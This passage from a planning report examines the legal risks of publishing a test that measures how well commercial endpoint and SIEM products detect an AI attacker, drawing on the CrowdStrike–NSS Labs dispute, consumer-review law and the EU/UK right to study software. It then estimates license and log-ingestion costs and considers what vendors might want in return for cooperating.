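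Finally, CrowdStrike accused NSS of taking trade secrets. The judge accepted that Falcon's detection methods were trade secrets, but read the report and found none in it. NSS had run a black-box test, which measures how a product responds to attacks without looking at how it works inside.

On harm, the judge thought CrowdStrike could publicly correct any wrong results. NSS had more to lose, because its business would be in jeopardy if any vendor could block publication of a test it disputed. A delayed report would also lose its value as new products came out. The judge found that the public interest strongly favored publication, and cited a new federal law on consumer reviews.

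Most of this reasoning would help the nonprofit, which also plans black-box tests that a vendor could respond to publicly. But the nonprofit would have accepted Falcon's standard terms by buying the product, whereas NSS denied ever accepting them. CrowdStrike could therefore point to clause 3.3(ix) and the published detection rate, without having to prove that the nonprofit knew about somebody else's contract.

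#### How the case ended

In December 2018 a different judge of the US District Court for the District of Delaware let two of CrowdStrike's claims against NSS continue, one for fraud and one for interfering with a contract. NSS had argued that the purchase order contained no false statement, since Constellation was the named customer. The judge replied that true statements can still be fraudulent if they create a false impression and nobody corrects it. At that stage the judge had to assume that CrowdStrike's account was true, so the ruling was not a finding that NSS had committed fraud.

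NSS and CrowdStrike settled confidentially in May 2019. NSS retracted the Falcon results, apologized, and acknowledged that its test was incomplete and that it had not properly enabled Falcon's prevention features. Tyz Law Group, which represented CrowdStrike, says in *Injunction & Public Apology* that it went back to court less than a year later to enforce the settlement and won an injunction and legal fees.

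NSS made its statement as part of a settlement that both companies wanted in order to end their legal costs, so it is weaker evidence about the test than an independent review would have been. But NSS did admit a specific and serious error. It ran the test with prevention turned off, so the results can't show how well the product prevents attacks.

The fraud claim is the easiest part of the case for an assessor to avoid. An assessor that can't buy a product under its own name may be tempted to ask a friendly company to order it, but that would turn a dispute about a publication ban into one about deception, where a judge would have much less sympathy for the assessor.

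### NSS Labs' antitrust suit

In September 2018 NSS sued CrowdStrike, Symantec, ESET and the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry association made up mostly of vendors. NSS alleged that the vendors had agreed with one another to forbid comparative testing in their licenses and to boycott testers who did not follow AMTSO's protocol, under which testers disclose their plans to vendors in advance. A vendor can ordinarily choose its own terms and customers, but US antitrust law can forbid competitors from making those choices together.

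MLex's *Cybersecurity testing standards under antitrust scrutiny at Justice Department* (2019) reported that the Justice Department had also opened a civil investigation in late February 2019 and asked the companies to keep relevant documents.

In June the US Department of Justice filed a brief in NSS's case, *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2019). US courts treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors, including some boycotts, as illegal without studying their effects, but Congress exempted standards bodies from this treatment if their procedures balance the interests involved. AMTSO claimed the exemption but conceded that vendors outnumbered testers among its members. The brief addressed only this exemption and urged the judge to make AMTSO prove that it qualified.

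In August 2019, the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the complaint in *NSS Labs, Inc. v. Symantec Corporation* without settling that question. The court found no facts suggesting that ESET or AMTSO had joined a conspiracy. ESET had voted against the protocol, and NSS had not alleged that ESET's licenses banned comparative tests. AMTSO's protocol was voluntary and did not deal with license restrictions. NSS had also failed to define the markets affected or show how much power the vendors had in them.

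The judge let NSS file a new complaint, which it did that month. CrowdStrike had already left the case under the May settlement. In December, before the judge had ruled on the new complaint, NSS Labs (2019) announced that it had dropped the rest of the suit. AMTSO then asked for its legal fees, and the judge denied the request in *NSS Labs, Inc. v. CrowdStrike, Inc* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2020).

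The nonprofit has no ruling on whether vendors would break antitrust law by agreeing to ban publication. It would need evidence of an agreement, since similar clauses in several licenses might only mean that the vendors' lawyers copied one another.

### The Consumer Review Fairness Act

In 2017 the Delaware judge cited the US Congress' *Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016* (2016), which voids clauses in standard contracts that stop customers from publishing a review, a "performance assessment" or a similar analysis of what they bought. It also forbids businesses to offer such clauses, and lets the Federal Trade Commission and state officials enforce the prohibition. A detection rate is a performance assessment, so the Act seems at first to solve the nonprofit's problem.

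The Act probably does not protect the nonprofit, because it covers only "an individual who is party to a form contract". A form contract has standard terms imposed on an individual who had no meaningful chance to negotiate them. US courts ordinarily read "individual" in a statute to mean a human being, and the nonprofit is an organization. *The Consumer Review Fairness Act May Require Changes to Your Online Terms*, by the law firm ZwillGen, similarly describes contracts between businesses as "likely not covered".

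In the Delaware case, the judge cited the Act as evidence that the public has an interest in performance tests, but didn't apply it to CrowdStrike's terms. Both parties were companies, and the Act's ban on these clauses applied only to contracts in effect on or after March 14, 2017, a month after the decision.

The Act might well protect an employee who bought a small subscription at home, accepted the standard terms personally and published a review. It would be much less likely to protect an employee who ordered 2,000 licenses with the nonprofit's money, because a judge would probably treat the nonprofit as the real customer. The vendor could also compare the order to the one that NSS allegedly arranged through Constellation.

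Even for individuals, the Act allows a contract to forbid disclosing trade secrets and confidential commercial information, or publishing content that contains damaging computer code. A vendor might use the first exception against someone who published its detection rules, and the second against someone who released the AI attacker's malware along with the results. The Act also lets the vendor sue for defamation.

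California has its own consumer-review law, but recent decisions have made it harder for customers to use. A state appeals court ruled that customers can't sue just because a contract contains a forbidden clause, according to the law professor Eric Goldman in *Appeals Court Shuts Down Bogus Private Enforcements of the 'Yelp Law'*. His *Another Court Shuts the Door on "Yelp Law" Drive-By Lawsuits* (2026) reports that another court ruled the same way in July. Goldman welcomed both rulings because lawyers had been suing over ordinary website terms to extract settlements, but he conceded that an unenforced clause can still discourage people from posting reviews. Like the federal Act, the California law protects consumers, so it offers little help to a nonprofit buying security software.

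### The right to study software in the EU and UK

European law gives the nonprofit a stronger right to run the test. Under Article 5(3) of the EU Software Directive, anyone entitled to use a copy of a program may "observe, study or test" how it functions without the copyright owner's permission. Their purpose must be to work out the ideas and principles behind the program, and they must do this while loading, displaying, running, transmitting or storing it as they are entitled to do. Article 8 voids contract terms that take this right away. After leaving the EU, the UK kept the same right in section 50BA of its Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, and section 296A voids contrary terms.

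The leading case is *SAS Institute v World Programming*, which the EU's highest court decided in 2012. World Programming had bought a learning edition of SAS's statistics software and studied its behavior to write a competing program. SAS said the license did not allow use for that purpose. The court held that a licensee who performs only acts the license covers can study the program even for a purpose outside the license. A nonprofit in London could use this ruling against a license that limits an endpoint product to "internal" security work, or against SentinelOne's ban on efficacy tests.

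It is less clear that the right covers a detection rate. Counting how often a product catches an attacker measures how good the product is, and a vendor could argue that this reveals no idea or principle behind it. An assessor who varies an attack to learn what triggers an alert is studying those principles, so the nonprofit would have a better argument if its plan included working out why some attacks succeeded and others failed.

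The right also doesn't cover everything an AI attacker might do. It allows watching the product while it runs, but reverse engineering falls under a separate, narrower provision meant mainly for making programs work together. An attacker that decompiled the endpoint product to find a way around it would probably be covered by neither the right nor that provision.

#### Publishing what the study found

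Neither the Directive nor the UK Act mentions publication. A vendor can argue that its ban does not contradict the right to study the program, because the customer can still study it and is only restricted from publishing the results.

The nonprofit should plan as if the right to study does not include a right to publish. The wording of the law favors the vendor, and the *SAS* court was not asked about a ban on disclosure. The nonprofit could still make a reasonable argument from the law's purpose. The *SAS* court let a company use what it had learned to build and sell a rival product, and it would be odd if a customer could use a test to compete with the vendor but not tell anyone the results.

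#### Cloud services

The right belongs to someone entitled to use a copy of a program. The nonprofit has copies of the software on its 2,000 machines but no copy of the detection system in the vendor's cloud, so the vendor could plausibly argue that the right does not apply to that system.

For most current endpoint products, the right would cover half of the test. The nonprofit could study what the installed software records and blocks without help from the cloud. But its headline detection rate would depend on both the installed software and the cloud service, and it can't easily separate their effects. The right fits a self-hosted SIEM better, because the whole program runs on the customer's machines.

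If US law governs a license, a UK nonprofit may also first have to persuade a judge that UK law's ban on contrary terms still applies to that license.

### Arguments about contract and public policy

No statute clearly protects the nonprofit, so a dispute over publication would depend on general legal principles. The vendor's best argument is freedom of contract, since the nonprofit bought the product after reading the terms or having the chance to read them. US courts have enforced standard software licenses since at least the 1990s, even when customers had no realistic chance to change them.

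The nonprofit might reply that federal copyright law preempts, or overrides, the ban. Copyright does not protect facts, and a detection rate is a fact, so a state's contract law arguably should not let a vendor control it. But in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a US appeals court enforced a license that restricted the use of telephone listings, also facts not protected by copyright. The court reasoned that a contract binds only those who agree to it, while copyright binds everyone. Another appeals court enforced a ban on reverse engineering in *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003).

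A 2022 decision, *ML Genius v. Google*, gave more support to this kind of argument. An appeals court in New York ruled that a lyrics website could not use its terms of service to stop Google from copying its transcriptions, because that was in effect a copyright claim. The ruling would be hard to apply to a publication ban, because reporting a detection rate doesn't copy anything. For the same reason, publishing the rate would not infringe the vendor's copyright, though the vendor might still claim that the nonprofit made unlicensed copies by running the product for a forbidden purpose.

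Free speech is a weaker defense than many researchers expect. The First Amendment restricts the government, and in *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991) the Supreme Court held that it did not shield a newspaper from a claim over a broken promise of confidentiality. The vendor would argue that the nonprofit also made a promise when it agreed to the publication ban.

Judges can refuse to enforce a contract term that harms the public, and the nonprofit has a decent argument that hospitals and banks need to know how well their defenses work against AI attackers. The Delaware judge was receptive to a similar argument in 2017, though only when deciding whether to block a report before trial. Judges are generally reluctant to strike down a term on this ground unless a legislature has shown it disapproves of such terms.

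Legislatures have done little beyond protecting consumers. A 2002 amendment to UCITA, a model state law on software contracts, was written to stop vendors from banning lawful public discussion of generally available products. But the amendment applies only in states that enact it, and only Maryland and Virginia had adopted UCITA itself by early 2003, according to FindLaw. A nonprofit contracting under either state's law should ask a lawyer whether that state enacted the amendment.

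Vendors also say the bans protect buyers from bad tests. Network Associates' lawyer Kent Roberts told eWeek that the company had seen benchmarks of outdated versions and wanted to talk to reviewers before they published. NSS's retraction supports the general worry about bad tests, since the 2017 report gave buyers a low ranking based on a badly configured product.

But a ban blocks good tests as well as bad ones, and it lets the company with the most to lose decide which tests are good. While New York was investigating it, Network Associates switched to milder wording that asked testers to contact the company and check that they had the right version, without requiring its approval. A judge might be less persuaded by a total ban after hearing that the vendor could have done the same. The nonprofit would also be in a better position if it had offered the vendor a chance to check the configuration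 before the test.

### When the assessor is a government body

A US federal agency has more protection than the nonprofit because procurement rules override some license terms. Officials can't commit money that Congress hasn't provided, so a standard contract clause makes an unlimited promise to cover a vendor's losses unenforceable against the agency, even if an employee clicked "I accept". The General Services Administration, which runs purchasing contracts for much of the government, has a standard clause that also places the license under federal law and bars the vendor from suspending or ending the service on its own except as the government contract allows. The government began rewriting its procurement rules in 2025, so an agency should check the version in its own contract.

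Publication bans are not on these lists of unacceptable terms, so an agency has to negotiate for the right to publish or argue that the ban conflicts with its legal duties. One such duty comes from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request an agency's records. The Act exempts confidential commercial information obtained from outside the government, and this exemption could cover a vendor's technical documents. The exemption would be harder to apply to a detection rate that the agency measured itself.

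A vendor would also have difficulty stopping a federal agency from publishing. The vendor normally has to bring contract claims through a special process that can award money but can't order the agency to stop. The vendor could still decline to sell to the agency again.

UK government bodies such as AISI often buy through framework contracts that take precedence over the vendor's terms. They should check that the framework permits publication, because otherwise the vendor's ban may still apply. The UK's Freedom of Information Act has exemptions for confidential information and commercial interests. To use the commercial interests exemption, the body has to weigh the public interest in disclosure, whatever its contract with the vendor says.

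None of this automatically protects a contractor or university that holds the license in its own name, even if a government agency pays for the test.

### The nonprofit's risks in the US and UK

Suppose a US nonprofit is about to publish a detection rate of 76% in breach of CrowdStrike's standard terms. The number's accuracy would be a good defense to a defamation claim, but not to a contract claim. The nonprofit would need a judge to rule the ban unenforceable, and the arguments for that are plausible but mostly untested.

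The vendor would have more trouble getting a useful remedy. The 2017 decision suggests that a US judge might refuse to block the report before trial. After publication, the vendor would have to prove how much money it lost, and contracts like SentinelOne's exclude damages for the most likely losses, so it might win the case but collect little.

In the UK, the nonprofit would have a better defense than in the US if the vendor objected to the test itself, at least for software on the nonprofit's own machines, but it would be in much the same position on publication. Under the Human Rights Act 1998, a judge generally has to find that the vendor would probably win at trial before blocking publication in the meantime. The same rule protects the press, but in 2018 the Court of Appeal still temporarily stopped the *Telegraph* from reporting information covered by confidentiality agreements. The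 court gave weight to the legal advice people had when they signed those agreements, so it might give less weight to a ban that an engineer accepted with a click.

Legal costs could matter more than the verdict. CrowdStrike and NSS fought for more than two years, and NSS gave up its results after winning the first round. Suppose the nonprofit sees a 10% chance of a lawsuit that would cost $400,000 to defend. The expected cost is $40,000, but the nonprofit would actually owe either nothing or $400,000, and the larger bill might close it down even if it eventually won. In England the loser usually pays much of the winner's costs, which helps a nonprofit with a strong case and increases the risk for one with a weak case. SentinelOne's terms have a similar effect in the US.

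The vendor can also hurt the nonprofit without suing. It can suspend or end the license if the terms allow it, and it can refuse the next order, since in both countries a company acting alone can usually choose its customers. This may not matter to an assessor that plans to publish only once, but publishing without permission is a much larger risk for one that wants to test every new AI model against current products, because it will need the vendor again within months.

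## Estimating license and log costs for a full test

Vendors set most prices for customers who will run a product for at least a year. The nonprofit wants to cover 2,000 machines for only ten days, so a minimum term can add more to its bill than a high price per machine. At current list prices, one SIEM and one endpoint product would cost about $83,000 if the endpoint vendor sells a one-month license, and more than $400,000 if the vendor requires a full year.

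### What vendors charge for

Many SIEM vendors use ingestion-based pricing, charging for each gigabyte of log data a customer sends. The customer can often get a lower price by committing to a daily volume, but then pays for that volume even on days when it sends nothing. Commitments for Sentinel, Microsoft's SIEM, last at least 31 days.

Splunk also sells processing capacity, and the cost depends mainly on how much searching and analysis the customer does, according to Splunk's *Pricing Options*. This may suit an assessor that collects a lot of data but runs few searches. Many of a SIEM's detection rules are themselves searches that run every few minutes, so turning on all the rules requires more capacity.

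Keeping and searching old logs can cost extra. Microsoft stores Sentinel data free for the first 90 days and then charges by the gigabyte per month. It also charges for searching logs in its cheaper storage tier, based on how much data each search scans.

Endpoint vendors usually charge per device, sometimes with a minimum or maximum order. Microsoft charges per user for Defender for Endpoint and per server for Defender for Servers. The users in a range are simulated, so the nonprofit should ask how Microsoft would count them.

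### How much log data the range produces

The nonprofit can estimate its ingestion bill with one formula:

**ingestion cost = range copies × hosts per copy × gigabytes per host per day × days × price per gigabyte**

If each host produces 0.5 GB a day, the test produces 50 × 40 × 0.5 × 10 = 10,000 GB. At about $5 per gigabyte, that would cost about $50,000.

The nonprofit can look up or choose every value in this formula except the gigabytes per host, for which published figures differ by a factor of about a hundred. At the low end, *Estimating Data Ingestion*, a planning guide from the security vendor LimaCharlie, estimates that a company with 200 to 1,000 endpoints would collect 2 to 8 GB a day by forwarding CrowdStrike's events, or about 10 MB per endpoint. Adding cloud, login, email and network logs would bring the total to 25 to 140 GB a day, or about 0.13 GB per employee.

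Detailed logging produces far more data. *DEHYDRATOR* (2025), a paper on storing records of system activity, reports that kernel logs, which record individual file, process and network operations, can exceed gigabytes a day on a single machine. *Stepping out of Flatland* (2023) describes a test network built for the US defense research agency DARPA, in which about 500 hosts with scripted users generated more than 17 billion events, or about 34 million per host. If each event took 500 bytes, each host would have produced about 17 GB over the whole exercise.

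Logging settings explain much of this range. Standard Windows auditing records little more than program starts. Many security teams add Sysmon, a free Microsoft tool that also logs network connections and changes to system settings (Audzeyeu, 2026, *Sysmon event IDs*). LimaCharlie estimates that verbose logging multiplies a source's volume by 2 to 10.

The figure of 0.5 GB per host per day is only a guess, though a reasonable one for hosts with fairly detailed logging. At Sentinel's current price of $4.30 per gigabyte, the test would cost $8,600 at 0.1 GB per host per day, $43,000 at 0.5 GB and $172,000 at 2 GB.

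The nonprofit should measure its own log volume before signing any agreement. One Splunk user replied to hensgr in *Advice on personal experience of data count of data sources per host* that the best method is to turn on the logs on 1 to 10 machines and measure the increase. The nonprofit could run one copy of its range for a day with the AI attacker inside. At 0.5 GB per host, this would produce 20 GB and cost $86 on Sentinel.

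### The SIEM bill

Microsoft publishes its prices, which vary by region. UnderDefense, which sells security monitoring, recorded the list prices for the East US region on October 20, 2026. Splunk's website offers prices only by quote, but the *GCloud 15 Price List* (2026), which the British reseller Somerford Associates filed for UK government buyers in January, shows Splunk's list prices in dollars. Elastic publishes rates that took effect in November 2025. The table applies these prices to 10,000 GB sent over ten days.

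| Option | List price | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Sentinel, pay as you go | $4.30 per GB | $43,000 |
| Microsoft Sentinel, commitment to 1,000 GB a day | $2,480 a day for 31 days | $76,880 |
| Microsoft Sentinel, commitment to 100 GB a day | $296 a day for 31 days, plus $2.96 per extra GB | $35,816 |
| Splunk Enterprise, 30 days | $755.55 a year per GB of daily capacity, charged for 30 days | $62,100 |
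| Splunk Enterprise, one year | $621 per GB of daily capacity | $621,000 |
| Splunk Cloud, one year | $822.25 per GB of daily capacity | $822,250 |
| Elastic Security Analytics Complete | $0.60 per GB, falling in steps to $0.11 | $1,100 to $3,300 |

A commitment to 1,000 GB a day is a bad choice for the nonprofit. It will send that much on the days it sends logs, but it would also pay for 21 days on which it sends nothing. At an illustrative $3 per gigabyte, the commitment would cost $93,000, and even at Microsoft's current lower rate it costs $34,000 more than paying as you go.

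The 100 GB commitment is the cheapest of the three Sentinel options because Microsoft bills any volume above a commitment at the same discounted rate. The nonprofit would waste only $6,216 on the 21 idle days and save $1.34 per gigabyte during the test.

This works only if all the logs count toward one commitment. Sentinel keeps logs in stores called workspaces, and the nonprofit may want one for each copy of the range. If all 50 copies sent their logs to a single workspace, a rule that counts failed logins might add up attempts from 50 unrelated attacks and raise an alert that no real company would have seen. A commitment normally applies to one workspace, but Microsoft lets workspaces in the same region share a commitment through a "dedicated cluster" if they ingest at least 100 GB between them.

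The Splunk figures cover Splunk Enterprise, which stores and searches logs, but not Enterprise Security, the separate product that includes most of Splunk's ready-made security detections. Somerford Associates lists the basic edition of Enterprise Security at $155.25 per gigabyte of daily capacity, or $155,250 for this test, and lists no 30-day version. Adding the 30-day Splunk Enterprise license would bring the total to about $217,000. A vendor that wants the test to happen could probably shorten the term, so the nonprofit should ask.

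The table gives a range for Elastic because the exact cost depends on where the price steps fall. Elastic charges $0.60 per GB for the first 50 GB each month and $0.33 per GB for the next 50, and the rate eventually drops to $0.11. The bill may be higher than the nonprofit expects from its raw logs, because Elastic measures the data after adding fields to each record and before compressing it. But even if this doubled the volume, ingestion would cost less than $7,000. Storing 10,000 GB would add about $190 a month at the lowest rate.

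Elastic also stopped charging per endpoint in March 2026, so this price includes its endpoint product. An Elastic test would therefore cost a small fraction of one that combined CrowdStrike and Sentinel. It would be a good first test for an assessor with little money, but a hospital that runs CrowdStrike would learn almost nothing about its own defenses from the result.

### The endpoint bill

At a round price of $100 per device per year, 2,000 endpoint sensors would cost $200,000. Over a ten-day test, that is $10 per device per day, compared with 27 cents for a customer that uses the software all year.

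CrowdStrike's *Tailored bundles to stop breaches* lists Falcon Pro at almost exactly this price, $99.99, but Falcon Pro lacks EDR. UnderDefense says EDR starts with Falcon Enterprise, which costs $184.99 per device per year or $19.99 per month. Licensing 2,000 devices would cost $369,980 for a year or $39,980 for a month.

The nonprofit therefore needs written confirmation from CrowdStrike that it can license 2,000 devices on monthly billing and cancel after one month. If it can, a test with Falcon Enterprise and pay-as-you-go Sentinel would cost $82,980. With an annual Falcon subscription, the test would cost $412,980.

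Falcon Enterprise may also be weaker than what some large companies run because it doesn't include CrowdStrike's identity protection, an add-on that monitors for stolen accounts and has no listed price. In AISI's Zero Energy range, the attacker's goal was an administrator's password hash, so this add-on could greatly affect the detection rate. The nonprofit should get a quote for it and report exactly which bundle it buys.

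Microsoft Defender for Servers would cost much less for a short test. A reviewer on the business software review site PeerSpot put Plan 2 at $15 per server per month. Microsoft bills by the hour, so ten days on 2,000 servers would cost about $10,000. A new customer might pay nothing, because the first 30 days are free.

Plan 2 could also reduce the Sentinel bill. Microsoft lets each Plan 2 customer ingest 500 MB of logs per machine per day for free, pooled across all its machines. For 2,000 machines this is 1,000 GB a day, the same volume as in the example. But the allowance covers only certain security logs, such as the Windows security event log and firewall records, so the nonprofit would still pay for Windows application and system logs. Microsoft's documentation doesn't list Sysmon records among the free types, but an Azure pricing page, *Modern cloud-native SIEM and intelligent security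 analytics*, does. Sysmon may produce much of the nonprofit's data, so the nonprofit should settle this before the test. It should also ask whether the allowance applies during the free 30 days.

Ordinary office computers need a different license. Costbench's *All Microsoft Defender for Endpoint Plans & Pricing*, a price-comparison page, listed the fuller version of Defender for Endpoint at $5.20 per user per month in August 2026. Even if Microsoft counted every machine in the range as a user, the licenses would cost only $10,400 a month.

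### What can push the cost up

**Rebuilt machines.** The nonprofit will wipe and rebuild every machine between attempts, and an endpoint product may register each rebuilt machine as a new device. After three rounds, the vendor's console could show 6,000 devices. If CrowdStrike charged for all of them, the monthly bill would rise from $39,980 to $119,940. The order form should say that the vendor will charge only for the number of machines running at the same time.

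Under hourly billing, Microsoft keeps charging for a server after it is shut down, until the customer releases the hardware reserved for it. Leaving 2,000 servers shut down for a week without releasing the hardware would waste about $7,000.

**Noisy attacks.** An AI attacker might scan every machine and try thousands of passwords, and each attempt adds a log entry. If this tripled log volume, the pay-as-you-go Sentinel bill would rise from $43,000 to $129,000.

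A spending cap that stops log collection once the bill reaches a limit could distort the results. It would stop collection during the noisiest attacks, which a SIEM is most likely to detect, so the measured detection rate would be too low. The nonprofit should instead set an automatic spending warning and keep a reserve in the budget, or choose a product with a flat price. For example, LimaCharlie charges a fixed monthly amount for each endpoint running LimaCharlie's own software, however much data the endpoint produces.

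Simulated users, which are scripts that open files, send email and browse the web as employees would, can produce a large share of the logs. If they produced half, removing them would save $21,500. It would probably also be the most damaging cut, because the nonprofit could no longer tell how often the product raises false alarms. The test needs that measurement because a product that raised an alert for every program that started would catch every attacker but be unusable.

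Tests of research detectors suggest that a quiet network can give misleading results. *How Far Should We Need to Go* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested five systems that learn a computer's normal activity and flag anything unusual. When normal activity changed often, three flagged more than 23% of harmless items even though there was no attack.

Xiao and colleagues also trained the systems on data from a test machine that had done little more than start up, and then on data from a real user's computer. With the real user's data, four of the five became worse at telling an attack from harmless activity. One fell from 0.94 to 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. They attribute this to the real user's downloads and network connections, which resembled what the attacker did. The training data also came from a different machine, which may explain part of the drop. Commercial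 products use rules and threat intelligence as well, so their results may not fall as far, but a test without simulated users would still probably make them look better than they are.

The nonprofit should keep its logs for at least two years in case a vendor disputes the results, since the dispute between CrowdStrike and NSS Labs lasted longer than that. At the prices UnderDefense recorded, keeping 10,000 GB in Sentinel's main tier costs $1,000 a month after the free 90 days, or $21,000 over two years. Sentinel's cheaper data lake tier costs $0.026 per gigabyte per month and bills for only a sixth of the original volume, to allow for compression. Keeping the same logs there for two years would cost about $910, and searching all of them once would cost $50.

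A customer may lose access to an endpoint product's cloud console when its subscription ends, so the nonprofit should export its alerts before then.

### Ways to cut the cost and what they do to the evidence

#### Free trials and discounted licenses

Microsoft waives charges on the first 10 GB a day in a new Sentinel workspace for 31 days, in up to 20 workspaces. The nonprofit could get 2,000 GB free, worth $8,600 at the pay-as-you-go price. The trial offers the same log analysis as the paid service, so using it wouldn't weaken the evidence.

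CrowdStrike's 15-day trial is long enough for the test, but it starts with only antivirus and USB device control. Trial users can add other modules at no extra cost. Unless the nonprofit added EDR, it would be testing an antivirus program and could not present the result as a test of CrowdStrike's full product.

The bigger obstacle is that the nonprofit isn't a prospective buyer, so it should use a trial only if the terms allow that or the vendor agrees in writing. This applies even to its one-day measurement of log volume.

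Splunk sells test and development licenses at 25% of the normal price, according to Somerford Associates. At that price, Splunk Enterprise and Enterprise Security would together cost about $194,000 for a year at 1,000 GB a day. The normal licenses for a single test cost $217,000, so the discount saves little on one test, but an assessor that tests every new AI model could use the same license all year. The discounted version of Enterprise Security is for "Test & Development Only". Customers ordinarily use such a license to try out changes before making them on a live system, so Splunk would need to confirm that it also covers attacks by an AI model.

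Academic programs usually limit software to teaching and noncommercial research by a university's own staff and students, so the nonprofit would probably need a university partner to hold the license and run the test. If an AI laboratory paid for the work, the vendor might consider it commercial. An academic license would provide equally good evidence if the academic edition has the same detection features as the paid one. A vendor may also donate licenses as part of a negotiated agreement.

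#### Cheaper storage and filtering

Sending logs straight to Sentinel's data lake costs $0.05 per gigabyte, plus up to $0.10 for processing. The whole test would cost at most $1,500 instead of $43,000, but Sentinel's alert rules can't read logs stored only in the data lake. If the nonprofit put everything there, Sentinel would miss attacks it would catch in normal use.

The data lake is useful for logs that no rule uses but that help explain an attack afterwards. If 60% of the logs were like this, the nonprofit could send 4,000 GB to the main tier and 6,000 GB to the data lake for about $18,100. It would first need to check which logs each active rule uses, since a rule whose data is missing may fail without warning.

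Filtering removes records before they reach the SIEM. LimaCharlie estimates that keeping only threats and blocked connections can cut a firewall's log volume by 90% or more. But an attacker who has stolen an administrator's password makes connections that the firewall allows, so this filter would delete much of the evidence of a successful attack.

Companies filter their logs too, so a test with a common filter may be more realistic than one that records everything. The nonprofit could keep full logs in 5 of its 50 copies and run the same rules on the full and filtered logs of the same attacks. If the filter hid attacks that the rules would otherwise have caught, the nonprofit could report both results. It should publish the filter either way.

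The nonprofit can also save money by sending only an endpoint product's alerts to the SIEM. Microsoft doesn't charge Sentinel customers for alerts from its Defender products, but it does charge for much of the detailed activity data behind them. With alerts alone, the SIEM can't find an attack that the endpoint product missed, so the nonprofit would learn little about what the SIEM adds.

#### Fewer copies

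Using 25 copies instead of 50 would halve the nonprofit's pay-as-you-go log bill and its endpoint bill. The evidence would still be sound but less precise. If the product caught the attacker in 19 of 25 attempts, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 57% to 89%, compared with 63% to 86% for 38 of 50. Monitoring only half of the 50 copies would have the same effect, because an attempt in an unmonitored copy can't show whether the product detects the attacker.

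The nonprofit could regain the lost precision by running the 25 copies twice, for ten days each. CrowdStrike charges by the month, so 1,000 devices would cost $19,990 whether the nonprofit used them for ten days or twenty. The range would still produce 10,000 GB of logs, and Sentinel would cost $32,856 with a 100 GB commitment. The same 50 attempts would therefore cost about $53,000, which is $30,000 less than under the original plan.

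This is the best saving for a CrowdStrike and Sentinel test, but only if CrowdStrike will sell a single month and won't charge again for rebuilt machines. The longer schedule also gives CrowdStrike more time to improve its detection rules during the test, so the nonprofit should compare results from the first ten days with those from the second ten.

#### Self-hosting

The nonprofit could run a SIEM on its own servers, which would keep the logs inside the range and the software version fixed throughout the test. Motadata, a vendor of monitoring software, notes that customers can run Elastic themselves for free under its Basic license. The free version may lack some paid detection features, in which case the test results would apply only to the free version. The nonprofit also has to check the Basic license for limits on testing and publication, just as it would for a paid license.

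Self-hosting Splunk still requires a license. The smallest workload license on Somerford Associates' list covers 25 virtual processors and costs $129,375, more than twice the price of the 30-day license for 1,000 GB a day.

A self-hosted SIEM also needs people who can set it up properly. Splunk charges $2,500 a day for remote consulting and $25,000 for its smallest setup package. Somerford charges £1,250 a day. A configuration error like NSS Labs' could force the nonprofit to repeat the test, which would cost far more than a few days of expert help.

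## Working out what vendors want in return

CrowdStrike could nearly halve the nonprofit's $82,980 budget by lending it the endpoint licenses, which cost $39,980. It could also send an engineer to set up the product and agree to let the nonprofit publish the results. The company would expect something in return, and the nonprofit will bargain better if it knows what its test is worth to a vendor and what the vendor can already get elsewhere.

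### What a vendor could gain

The nonprofit's most valuable offer is probably a log of each attack. Vendors already get their products' telemetry under their standard terms, but it doesn't distinguish the attacker's activity from that of simulated users, and it omits any step the product failed to record. The nonprofit will know every command the model ran. If the product misses 12 of 50 attacks, the vendor's engineers could use the logs of those 12 to find out why.

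Vendors already get something similar from AV-Comparatives (2025), an Austrian testing organization that ran 50 attacks against each of 12 endpoint products and gave each vendor the details of the attacks its product missed. It withheld files made with commercial attack tools because the tools' licenses restrict sharing them with vendors. AV-Comparatives said these restrictions stop vendors from focusing on the tools instead of the techniques. The nonprofit could do the same with programs written by an unreleased model, describing what each one did without handing it over.

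AV-Comparatives' staff carry out their attacks largely by hand, using methods associated with known hacking groups. An AI model might find 50 routes to the same password hash, trying another whenever the product blocks one. Vendors would want records of these attacks early, because the records lose much of their value once the model is on sale and vendors can run it themselves. Some vendors would rather have access to a restricted model than records of its attacks, but the nonprofit can't offer that because the model's developer decides who may use it.

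Vendors can also use a good result in advertising. SE Labs, a British testing company, doesn't charge vendors for tests but afterwards sells them consultancy and the right to use its logo and promote their results, according to its *Endpoint Protection Test Plan 2024 Q3* (2024). The nonprofit could offer promotional rights for free, as long as the vendor quotes the whole result.

The vendor might instead want only to be paid. At Splunk's list price of $2,500 a day, five days of an engineer's time would cost $12,500. If the nonprofit can afford this, paying is the simplest arrangement because the nonprofit then owes the vendor nothing else.

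### What a vendor could lose

The biggest risk for a vendor is a bad public result. CrowdStrike scored 97.7% in AV-Comparatives' 2025 test, and all ten products that passed scored at least 95.3%. If the nonprofit reported a detection rate of 76%, CrowdStrike's customers would ask what had gone wrong.

The drop would be even larger than it looks, because AV-Comparatives used a stricter measure than the nonprofit would. It divided each attack into three phases and averaged the share of attacks that a product had stopped by the end of each phase. CrowdStrike stopped 92% in the first phase and the rest in the second, so it scored (92 + 100 + 100) ÷ 3 = 97.3% for automatic blocking. A separate score for reporting attacks brought its total to 97.7%. The nonprofit would count any alert before the attacker reached its goal, and by that measure all 12 products would have scored close to 100%.

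A rate of 76% would therefore suggest either that the AI attacker was much harder to catch than AV-Comparatives' attacks, or that the nonprofit had set up the product badly. The vendor would want to rule out a bad setup before anyone published the rate.

Investors are already nervous about AI attackers. Fortune (2026) reported that shares in CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, SentinelOne and four other security companies fell by 5% to 11% after news of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model leaked in early 2026. A published test in which such a model got past a named product could do more damage than news that the model exists.

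Vendors also worry about revealing how their products work, since attackers could study published alerts to learn what a product detects. They do accept some disclosure. For example, AV-Comparatives published the main settings that each of the ten certified vendors, including CrowdStrike, had changed for the test.

A vendor may also be helping a competitor. Anthropic launched its first dedicated security product, Claude Code Security, in February 2026, according to CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic’s Claude Mythos And ‘Project Glasswing’*. A vendor might give its alerts to a nonprofit but refuse if Anthropic were paying for the test and receiving the logs.

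### What vendors already get from product testers

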